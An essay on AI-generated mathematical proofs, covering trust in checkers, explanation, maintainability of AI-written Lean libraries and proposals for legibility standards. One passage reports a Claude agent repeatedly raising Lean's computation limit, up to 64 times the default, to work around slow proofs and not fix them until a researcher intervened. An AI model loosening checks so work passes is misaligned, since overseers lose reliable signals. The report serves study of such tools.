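Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* if it rests on reasoning alone, as mathematics is usually thought to, and *a posteriori* if it rests on observation. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem was an exception. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Tymoczko said that traditional proofs are convincing, formalizable and surveyable. Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and could in principle be formalized, but it was not surveyable, because nobody could go through its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted the calculations because they trusted the computer, and that trust depended on facts about hardware and software, much as trust in a telescope depends on facts about lenses. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment, that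 the four-colour theorem was therefore the first theorem people knew a posteriori, and that mathematics could no longer claim more certainty than natural science.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a colleague can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same is true of a computer's proof. The possibility of a mistake is a reason to doubt that a proof is correct, but it doesn't make the proof a new kind of proof. Teller is right, but Tymoczko was also asking how people know the theorem is true, and calling the proof ordinary doesn't answer that for somebody who can't check it.

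Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, agreed that calculation is partly empirical but denied that this was new. Anyone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on beliefs about the marks they made, namely that they made no slip and read the result correctly. By this standard, people have always known a good deal of mathematics a posteriori. The 800 or so mistakes in the handwritten part of the four-colour proof support this view. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof at Berkeley, listeners over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while those under 40 could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

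Tyler Burge argued the opposite in 1998, that people can know such theorems a priori. He compared computers with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long argument may rely on a lemma she remembers proving, without proving it again or inferring it from her memory's track record. In Burge's view, she is entitled to trust her memory unless she has a reason not to, and her grounds for believing the lemma are still the reasoning she remembers. He thought that a computer carrying out steps people designed and understand extends their reasoning in the same way.

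This fits Appel and Haken, who knew what their program was doing at every stage, but not an AI system like Claude, because nobody understands in comparable detail how it arrives at a proof. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey argue that a proof checker solves this problem. The checker applies rules that people wrote and could apply themselves, so its result can still give a priori knowledge, no matter how opaque the source of the proof is.

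Duede and Davey's solution works only while users have no reason to distrust the checker. Lean users got such a reason in July 2026, when the kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. People now guard against such bugs by comparing the results of several independent checkers, much as a laboratory confirms a measurement. Duede and Davey could reply that these tests only establish that a machine is fit to reason on people's behalf. But if users would lose their confidence without the tests, the tests seem to be part of their grounds for it.

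Dag Prawitz's 2008 position is the most convincing. He agreed with Tymoczko that people know such theorems only a posteriori, but pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. Mathematical practice fits his view. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how mathematicians came to accept large computer proofs by asking for reusable code, separately stated computational lemmas and sanity checks. This brought their standards closer to those of natural science, as Tymoczko expected, but it did not make theorems less certain or lead mathematicians to accept experiments in place of proofs. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) notes that extensive calculations already suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody counted them as a proof. A formal proof would cover every zero,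 including the infinitely many that are always left untested when zeros are calculated one at a time.

### Trusting Lean and trusting people

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". Mathematicians are free to doubt whatever they have not convinced themselves of, and Friedman argues that doubting is also how they learn. One example, from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing soon becomes convinced that there can't be one, but people who rely on a Lean certificate skip this exercise.

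Mathematicians already rely on authority, since hardly anyone reads every proof they cite. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede accept this, but say that a proof is special because a reader can in principle check it without taking anyone's word. Kenny Easwaran calls a similar property "transferability", meaning that an expert will become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check of the Riemann proof, which gives them some independence, but they still have to trust the checker. People who cite Alpöge's proof are relying, for now, on programs that can confirm a step without explaining its purpose, whereas people who cite Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are relying on specialists who have followed it and can answer questions about it.

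Stuart Shanker claimed in 1987 that Appel and Haken's 1976 work on the four-colour problem had not proved a theorem at all, because readers could not see the rule that produced their configurations. Secco and Pereira reply that the published description of the programs gives the rule, and that a person could follow it by hand given enough time. People therefore understood the plan of the four-colour proof, even though they could not check all its calculations. The Riemann proof is different because nobody can yet explain the central part of its plan, although a patient person could check any single step.

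*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes logical proofs from intelligible ones. A machine can check a logical proof, while an intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some such ideas. The essay appeared four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. De Toffoli and Duede say that a real solution needs both kinds of proof and that OpenAI had supplied only an answer. They cite the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes and says it wants a proof for the understanding as well as the certainty.

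This is partly a proposal about how to use the words "proof" and "solution". Whatever people call Alpöge's files, the Riemann hypothesis is true and mathematicians can use it. The more substantial claim is that mathematicians who have only the certificate are missing something.

### What people learn by following a proof

A small puzzle shows what could be lost. Suppose each domino covers two neighbouring squares of a chessboard. If you cut off two opposite corner squares, 62 squares remain, but 31 dominoes can't cover them. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement. A short proof uses the colours of the squares instead. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can only cover 31 of each.

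Anyone who has followed the short proof knows the reason for the failure, which the computer's list of failed arrangements doesn't give. They also know which details matter. The missing squares don't have to be corners, because removing any two squares of the same colour has the same effect, and the argument works for any board with an even number of squares on each side. They have a method, counting colours, that they can try on pieces of other shapes. And they have a new question, which is whether the dominoes always fit if the missing squares have different colours. (On an ordinary chessboard they do.)

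Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory. Mark Steiner suggested in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that one can change the property and see how the result changes. The colour count fits this description well. Philip Kitcher thought that explanations unify a subject by deriving many results from a few patterns of argument. Counting colours does this too, but so does checking every case, which works for any finite problem without explaining any of the results. In 1980 the mathematician E. R. Swart argued that if the four-colour proof doesn't explain its theorem, then no proof by exhaustion does, however few cases it has. If Swart is right, the complaint about the four-colour proof has little to do with computers, because someone who checked a dozen cases by hand might not understand why the theorem was true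 either.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had proposed the chessboard puzzle as a challenge for theorem-proving programs in 1964, wrote in *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that making the four-colour proof more elegant, intelligible and convincing would take more use of the computer, not less. He wanted people to prove that a program could output "yes" only if the theorem was true, and then run it once. Gonthier came close to this in 2004, which made the proof more convincing but no more intelligible.

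William Thurston, a topologist who won the Fields Medal, thought that mathematicians' real product was understanding. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which Weatherall and Wolfson quote, he wrote that the controversy over the four-colour proof arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. He compared them to beginners with a computer who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize they didn't really want a list.

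Readers can learn a lot from an argument they can follow, even if it is wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson's main example is *Analysis Situs*, the error-filled paper in which Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology in 1895. Poincaré later claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it has the same homology as one (roughly, the same number of holes of each kind). He then found a counterexample and asked a better question, now known as the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that question led to three Fields Medals and the offer of a fourth, which Grigori Perelman declined. Kempe's mistaken proof of 1879 also helped people who worked on map colouring. These examples don't show that most errors are useful, because mathematicians are more likely to remember errors that led to progress.

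### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want when they set out to solve problems. He starts with the goal of solving as many as possible, then adds that somebody must verify the proofs, because the first goal alone would reward false ones. A verified proof may still be incomprehensible, so somebody must also explain it clearly, and other mathematicians must digest and accept it. Finally, the theorem has to become part of the standard theory, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable. The Riemann proof has completed only the first two stages, solution and verification.

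| Stage | What it provides | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A proof | Finished on 16 November |
| Verification | Confidence that the proof is correct | Certified the day after its release |
| Exposition | A clear account of the argument | Partial guides, which leave the hardest part unexplained |
| Acceptance | Mathematicians who have absorbed the ideas | People accept the theorem, but few can use the method |
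| Canonicalization | A place in textbooks and the standard theory | Still to come |

Before AI, success at one stage usually brought success at the others. Solving a hard problem often took a new technique, and researchers formed a community around it, trained students in it and wrote textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore judge progress by the number of solved problems. Tao expects this to stop working because of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. AI companies have strong incentives to produce solutions and weaker ones to work on the other stages. Tao warned in August that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and Alpöge released such a proof three months later.

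AI systems will probably get better at exposition, but Tao thinks a text can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he says he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers. This is one exceptional reader's experience, and a clearer paper might have taught him just as much. But it suggests that readable prose alone won't take a proof past the third stage.

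Tao has also argued that an AI solution can spoil a problem as a source of new ideas. He gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example five days before OpenAI announced its solution. Weather forecasters already know from experience what they can and can't do with the equations, so a yes-or-no answer would change their work little. He thought work on the problem had been on track to lead, with AI's help, to both a solution and the next round of progress, and that a solution mostly generated by AI could ruin the problem's value for later work.

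The mathematician Geordie Williamson made a similar complaint about Hadamard matrices, square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. According to 凤凰网科技's *千禧年数学难题被AI一周攻克，陶哲轩却说整个学科正面临危机* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New Yorker* feature, Alpöge posted several new ones in August as long strings of plus and minus signs. Anyone can check a grid by comparing its rows, but it doesn't show how to construct the next one. Anthropic declined to publish the derivations or the logs of the run. Williamson said it was as if someone had sprayed weedkiller over the whole garden of mathematics. Mathematicians lacked an explanation in this case partly because Anthropic had decided not to share what it had.

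### Uses for a theorem that nobody can explain

Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even if nobody understands why, especially when other results depend on it. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that assume only the versions Alpöge proved now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone has read his proof.

One of them concerns a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. The test puts a number n through a quick calculation with a series of different bases. A prime passes every time. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that, if the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions holds, any n that isn't prime must fail for some base below 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 300-digit number this means fewer than a million calculations. Until November 2026 a number that passed them all was certain to be prime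 only if the hypothesis was true, and now it is certain. (The practical gain is small, because mathematicians already had other tests that did not depend on the hypothesis.)

A certificate is less useful to somebody who needs a slightly different theorem. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857…, repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes p have the longest possible cycle, p − 1 digits, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions that the theorem about Dirichlet L-functions does not cover. A specialist who understood why Alpöge's proof works could begin to judge whether the argument extends to those functions.

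An argument that people understand but can't rely on also causes trouble. Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof, and *After Math* cites Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn's complaint that it became a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Hales and his colleagues formalized the Kepler proof because the referees could not certify the written one.

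### Whether unexplained theorems slow a field down

The evidence on this consists of individual cases, and Thurston's essay contains one of the most detailed. Early in his career he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a conventional style that assumed a lot of background knowledge. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, because they thought he was solving all its interesting problems. He believed many were left. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and many people took them up.

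Thurston's comparison suggests that explanation matters, but it is not a clean experiment. People may have left foliations because they did not want to compete with someone as fast as Thurston. Thurston also saw the later work as the success, while Jaffe and Quinn called it a roadblock.

Bessis (2026) describes a smaller case in *The fall of the theorem economy*. After leaving academia, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and he never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a young mathematician would do it, but now thinks that by claiming the result he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". In contrast, other researchers have cited an unfinished paper he never submitted to a journal dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its language. Bessis says the paper's real innovation was its definitions, which made his second-best theorem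 easy to state and prove. If this is typical, people who receive only a certified theorem may be missing the part they would have used most.

Dissatisfaction with the first proof of the four-colour theorem, however, seems to have encouraged mathematicians to keep working on it. Thomas wrote in 1998 that the theorem was not yet fully understood, but he was introducing a survey of recent progress, which included the simpler proof, equivalent formulations and generalizations. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that the latest proof has given mathematicians new insights into graphs. But the mathematicians who kept working could all read Appel and Haken's strategy, and only the cases were too numerous for them to work through.

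It is too early to tell what effect the AI proofs will have. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were not getting much from it. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their stronger theorem two months later, but they had been working on the problem before OpenAI's announcement, so their theorem doesn't show whether OpenAI's proof helped or hindered anyone. The October release did help Alpöge, who built on an argument from it.

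## What does an unreadable proof or program cost to maintain?

A proof that Lean has accepted stays valid for anyone who keeps the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. It may need updating when somebody wants to combine it with newer results, because Mathlib's contributors rename theorems and generalize definitions, and a proof that relied on the old form may stop compiling. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) found that six libraries that build on Mathlib used at least five different versions of it. A Lean project can load only one version at a time, so anyone who needs theorems from two of these libraries may have to update one of them first. Programs also need upkeep because users ask for new features, attackers find new weaknesses, and code that a superoptimizer tuned for one processor may be slow on the next.

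### What makes a proof reusable

Mathlib constructs the real numbers from infinite sequences of fractions, but as Asher and Pellegrino point out, all but a few of its files use the real numbers only through general facts, such as a + b = b + a. Programmers call such a set of facts an interface. If Mathlib's contributors changed the construction, they would have to prove those facts again, but the thousands of proofs that use them would still work. If those proofs referred to the sequences directly, the contributors would have to repair every one.

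AI systems can prove hard theorems without building good interfaces. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) asked Claude Code to formalize a standard theorem in algebraic geometry from a textbook proof. Over nine active days, it produced about 5,000 lines that Lean accepted. One of the researchers reviewed the code and judged that Claude had written only one of its 62 definitions properly. One of the others only gave a name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of a space X. Lean's automatic tactics recognize "<" but not the new name, so they can fail where they would otherwise have worked. Other definitions covered only the case that Claude needed, so anyone with a slightly different case would have to start again or prove that the two versions match.

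Claude and another AI agent, Codex, spent two weeks responding to the review. They reorganized the files and made every specific change to a theorem that the reviewer requested, but the definitions did not noticeably improve. The reviewer had also asked for an interface to cohomology, one of the theorem's main concepts. A person would have looked for a few important properties, but the agent added a lemma whenever a later proof needed one and ended up with almost 800 lines. Ilin and Nugent argue that a program can check whether an old name is gone, but not whether a definition is good, because that depends on proofs nobody has written yet. This was one project with one reviewer, and newer agents may do better. The lemma-extracting tool *Proof-Refactor* (2026) might help, but its developers tested it only on single files, not whole libraries.

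### The sphere-packing dispute

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's problem by proving that the densest packing of equal balls fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 25.4%. She and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, started formalizing the proof in 2024. With several colleagues, they wrote a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of Lean. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted a proof that others could read, maintain and reuse.

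Math Inc. began contributing in November 2025, then went silent. According to the Sphere Packing Project, the company's chief executive met Hariharan on 30 January 2026 and said that its AI system, Gauss, had finished the eight-dimensional proof. Gauss took five days to do work that the team had expected to take six more months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). It then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks from the published paper. The eight-dimensional code grew to 80,000 lines before a clean-up cut it to 60,000. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* puts the 24-dimensional proof at about 120,000 lines, and Math Inc. gives a total of roughly 200,000.

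Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, called the formalization of Viazovska's theorem "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted the theorem. Avigad, who is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, said the participants had wanted to understand the result better and build a library for later work. They worried that if Math Inc. declared the project finished, nobody would have a reason to improve the code. Bessis argued that the company had taken the credit for being first and left no reward for cleaning up. He said the proof had no intelligible interface, and asked who would merge a "200,000-line unaudited vibe-coded blob" into the shared library.

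"Unaudited" was unfair as a criticism of correctness. Before the announcement, the project's maintainers had confirmed that Gauss had not altered their definitions, checked the axioms and run a separate checking tool. But they agreed with the criticism of the interface. In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan (2026) opened, Chris Birkbeck used Codex to list 161 new definitions and, after a brief look, found almost no supporting lemmas. The one exception he noticed was a less general copy of a definition already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues also found proofs hundreds of lines long, as well as proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2.

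Math Inc. said in its announcement that organizing and maintaining formal proofs would be harder than producing them, and promised to help keep the code usable. The company had already used Gauss to cut the two proofs from a peak of 500,000 lines. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. told Scientific American that he could see why the company's silence had looked like deliberate secrecy, and that the company would be more careful in future. In *Formalizing modular forms*, Loeffler (2026) called the shortened code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

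A stronger defence of such code is that the theorem is itself an interface, since anyone can cite it without reading the proof. This is true of the sphere-packing theorem, partly because people wrote the definitions in its statement. But other mathematicians are more likely to need the general facts that Gauss proved along the way. Birkbeck hoped that one of these, a result about modular forms, would eventually be added to Mathlib. Modular forms are a family of highly symmetric functions used in Viazovska's proof. Gauss had deleted the result during a clean-up because the main theorem did not need it. Math Inc. restored it within an hour of Birkbeck mentioning it, but nothing prevents a tool designed only to shorten code from deleting such results.

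The maintainers kept the code as a separate proposal instead of merging it immediately, and began rewriting it with Math Inc. and volunteers. In their April paper, they reported that cutting the 80,000 lines to 60,000 had been harder than generating the proof. They were still working out how closely Gauss had followed their plan, and thought they might replace some parts with new proofs. So people had enough incentive to start cleaning up, although the job was far from finished.

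### Keeping AI-written libraries apart

Shortly before Math Inc.'s announcement, in *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users what would go wrong if AI systems wrote and maintained a huge library of poor code. He admitted he had no coherent argument against such a library. Several people predicted that it would come to require too much computation to compile. Joseph Myers suspected that excess length would multiply across layers of lemmas, so three layers that were each ten times too long would make a proof 1,000 times too long. Birkbeck worried that people would stop contributing to Mathlib if a rough version of their work already existed.

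Tau Ceti is testing the idea under stricter rules, with support from the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib. People decide what mathematics it should contain and write the review criteria, while AI agents write and review the code. It builds on Mathlib and follows Mathlib's design decisions. Its contributors don't submit its code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors can take material from it and rework it. Mathlib therefore doesn't depend on Tau Ceti, and poor code in Tau Ceti can't break it. An automatic updater picks a recent version of Mathlib, and agents repair whatever the change breaks before the updater picks another. AINTLIB, a number theory library, uses agents on four Claude accounts for similar upkeep.

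Asher and Pellegrino compared Tau Ceti and three other AI-written libraries with Mathlib and two other libraries in which people review every contribution. A private declaration is a definition or theorem that other files cannot use.

| Library | Written by | Thousands of lines | Private declarations | Text in declarations used exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 2,358 | 1.1% | 31% |
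| CSLib | People | 49 | 4.1% | 36% |
| PhysLib | People | 207 | 3.4% | 43% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 713 | 17.2% | 37% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 6,500 | 14.0% | 42% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1,836 | 18.7% | 51% |
| Atlas | AI | 1,805 | 37.1% | 61% |

The clearest difference is in private declarations. Making a minor lemma private lets its author change it without breaking other files, but anyone else who needs it must edit the file or prove it again. The last column separates the groups less well, since PhysLib scores slightly worse than Tau Ceti. AI-written proofs also state more intermediate facts that other proofs can't cite. The one-off proofs in Mathlib's archive do this about as often as Tau Ceti's proofs, so aiming at a particular theorem may be part of the cause. Asher and Pellegrino also caution that Mathlib has had years of reorganization and the other libraries have not.

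Mathlib is unlikely to remain the only important library. In *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, Cosme Llópez (2026) expects many groups to maintain their own libraries, with agents keeping the different versions compatible. In the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of Isabelle proofs, people already keep many independent projects working as the software changes.

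### What it costs to change a verified program

The best-known figures on re-verifying software come from seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core's 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. They also estimated how much extra proof work different changes required.

| Change | Work to verify it again |
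|---|---|
| Small local optimizations | Little, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new command that combines existing ones | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts and memory management | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions for replying to a message | About one person-year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code. But it created and deleted permissions where the rest of the proof had assumed this could not happen, so the team had to revise facts that applied to the whole system. The work a change requires depends less on its size than on how many other parts rely on what it alters. These figures date from when people wrote proofs by hand. AI agents could now do much of the work, but somebody still has to decide what should replace an assumption that is no longer true.

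Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, recorded 78 professional developers working on ordinary software for 3,148 hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time trying to understand programs. Developers should need more time for this when the code is harder to understand.

So far, experiments have not shown that AI assistance makes code harder for other people to change. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues had developers add a feature to a web application, some with AI assistance and some without. Other developers then extended the results without AI, and neither their speed nor the quality of their code differed significantly according to whether AI had been used in the first stage. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. However, the developers who used AI supervised it, and the program was small, so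 the result is weak evidence about large programs that nobody has read. AI tools have also changed considerably since then. Asher and Pellegrino cite other studies in which AI coding tools made software more complex and developers reorganized it less often.

People may also understand their own code less well if AI helped to write it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on debugging questions.

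### Whether regeneration can replace maintenance

If a machine can write a program and its proof cheaply, people may need to maintain only the specification and have the machine regenerate both whenever something changes. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, already has people write the specifications for its Hex algebra libraries and AI agents write the code and proofs. It says the results are competitive with the best unverified software. CryptOpt's users can similarly keep their readable source and repeat the search for each new processor.

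Regeneration works well if the specification covers everything users rely on and proofs are easy to find. The average of two whole numbers meets both conditions, so nobody needs to understand the old formula to generate a new one. A theorem can meet them too, if other people cite only its statement. When a Mathlib update breaks the proof, an AI system can prove the same statement again, and users won't notice. Long proofs may still take a lot of time to regenerate. According to Cosme Llópez, Claude took eleven days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, even though mathematicians already had a written proof.

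Regenerating a program can cause harm when users rely on something the specification leaves out. Suppose the only requirement for a file compressor is that compressing and then decompressing a file gives the original back. One version might add 1 to every byte before storing it, and its replacement might add 2. Each meets the requirement on its own. But the old version stores the letter A, which is byte 65, as 66, and the new one reads that back as 64, the symbol @. Every file saved with the old version would come back wrong. The maintainers could prevent this by specifying the file format, but only if they knew that the format mattered.

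Lemmas in a library raise the same problem. If other files cite them, a new proof of the main theorem with different lemmas will break those files. Maintainers could fix the list of lemmas in advance, but this means designing an interface, the task that the agents in Ilin and Nugent's project did worst. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) also reports that narrow or subtly wrong early definitions are a typical reason AI-built libraries need laborious rewriting.

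Generating a new program doesn't explain why the old one failed. The archive reader in lean-zip crashed because it used the size stated in a file without checking it. A new version written from the same incomplete requirements could crash the same way. During an outage, somebody has to find the input that causes the crash and work out which requirement is missing, perhaps in minutes. Someone who can read the code can trace the crash to the unchecked size, but if the code is unreadable, people have to experiment or ask an AI system.

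AI systems are often good at this, and a Claude agent found the lean-zip bug, but they can also work around a problem without fixing its cause. In Ilin and Nugent's project, some proofs took too long for Lean to check. For several days the agent kept changing the limit on how much work Lean could do, at one point setting it to 64 times the default. It looked for a better solution only after a researcher told it to make everything work within the default limit. Part of the solution was to split the long proofs into named lemmas, which also made them easier to maintain.

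Owners who can't change their code themselves also depend on whoever runs the generator. Math Inc. released Gauss's proofs but declined to share the history of how Gauss developed them. Tau Ceti's organizers acknowledge that the most capable agents are commercial products and that contributors generally have to pay for their own. Ilin and Nugent used a $200 subscription that a university lab funded, but estimated that their Claude usage would have cost about $13,000 at list prices. If a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model, the owner may need to switch to another system, which will be easier if the new system has access to the specification, code and tests.

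## Should legibility be required alongside correctness?

Unreadable proofs and programs are hard to learn from and to maintain, so some mathematicians would refuse them unless they come with an explanation. Others think a successful check is enough, provided people understand the specification and the checker. Some would also require the statement or specification to be readable, but not the proof. Others would accept checked results immediately and give more credit to whoever explains them later.

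### Requiring an explanation

Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem takes on a duty to explain it. At a minimum, authors should say what they did, which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. Huiberts considers this an ordinary demand, since journals send papers back for poor exposition and conferences reject them for it. By that standard, Huiberts calls the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 "easy rejects".

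Huiberts adds that unexplained results can do harm. Some ChatGPT users had already found results that were in the release and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published them. OpenAI did not explain the results itself, and it took away its customers' reason to explain them. The release was still of some use to other mathematicians, since Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis built on it.

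Tao suggests testing the authors as well as the text. If they can't give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk on the result, he thinks nobody should publish it. He would call a proof that no person can explain incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. Authors could not pass this test with generated prose alone, because an audience can ask questions. The Riemann proof would not pass yet, since nobody can explain its central part.

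Few institutions have gone this far. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and more than 2,600 people have signed, lists understanding among the things that proofs provide. It asks professional organizations to set standards for AI results, and says these "might include" human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification, cross-checks or outside review. A society could therefore follow the declaration without requiring an explanation. The declaration is firmer in holding that human authors alone are responsible for correctness and that results belong in peer-reviewed outlets. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who welcomed the declaration, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

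Existing policies deal more with disclosure and the volume of submissions than with legibility. According to the declaration, many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing the use of AI tools. In 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, began rejecting review articles and position papers because language models had made them too easy to write. The mathematician Timothy Chow mentions this rule in a thread on the Lean community's chat (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025, in *Discussion*).

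The thread was about a proposal by Emily Riehl, another mathematician, to hold AI-generated proofs to a higher standard than human ones by requiring both a text in ordinary language and a formal proof. Riehl argues that mathematicians have more evidence for a human proof than the paper contains, since its author can often fill a gap when somebody finds one. Riehl also thinks that formalizing the most delicate arguments would let authors focus the written version on the main ideas.

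Chow replied that no clean line separates human proofs from AI ones. He had sat on a committee that gave a prize to a proof that depended on a Mathematica notebook. Running the notebook required a paid licence and a component he had to request from one of the authors by email. He also warned that if admitting to AI assistance meant months of work with a proof assistant, people would lie about it. Jason Rute had met a doctoral student who was already hiding that a language model had supplied a key idea. These are good objections to a special rule for AI, but they have less force against Huiberts's duty, which applies to every author whatever tools they use.

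### Trusting the specification and the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro want a safeguard that works even when nobody understands the AI system that produced an output. Requiring people to follow every proof would limit this safeguard to proofs simple enough to follow. They divide the work into finding a method, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI could do most of this, but Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it is complete.

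They compare their plan to drug approval. Nobody could deploy a potentially harmful AI system without proving that it met agreed standards, and powerful chips would be built to run only code that comes with such a proof. They do not expect to prove much about neural networks directly, because their inner workings are too messy. Instead, AI would find useful methods and express them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

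The British research agency ARIA has funded related work since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. It originally hoped to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks mathematical safety guarantees. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ARIA dropped a plan to develop specialized AI systems for this purpose because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

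In *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, says that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026. The programme has moved £18 million into verification tools and is concentrating first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. In a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro likewise says he is focusing on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. Both are first trying to verify particular pieces of infrastructure, which is much easier than proving that a general AI system is safe.

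### Requiring readable statements

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to be able to audit these carefully. The programme is funding tools to help them by flagging edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In mathematics, Comparator's separate challenge file has a similar purpose.

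If statements had to be readable, the one-line formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would pass, but the classification of finite simple groups might not, because its statement relies on thousands of lines of definitions.

This rule takes far less work to follow than one requiring a readable proof, because specifications are usually much shorter than proofs. But a readable specification can still be incomplete, as IronFleet's was, and readers can easily overlook what is missing. The rule also does little to help people who want to reuse a proof's methods or lemmas.

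### Accepting the proof now and explaining it later

In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which answer the question "how would you think of that?" A proof usually begins with definitions, but a motivated explanation introduces a definition only when the reader can see what problem it solves. It may also begin with a wrong idea, show where that idea fails, and then repair it.

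The formula for averaging two numbers could have such an explanation. Adding the numbers first can cause an overflow. Halving them first avoids this but can give the wrong answer. For 13 and 7, rounding down each time, it gives 6 + 3 = 9 instead of 10, because each halving loses a half. This error occurs only when both numbers are odd, which means that both have a 1 in the last binary column. The formula therefore uses AND and XOR to treat columns where both numbers have a 1 separately from columns where only one does.

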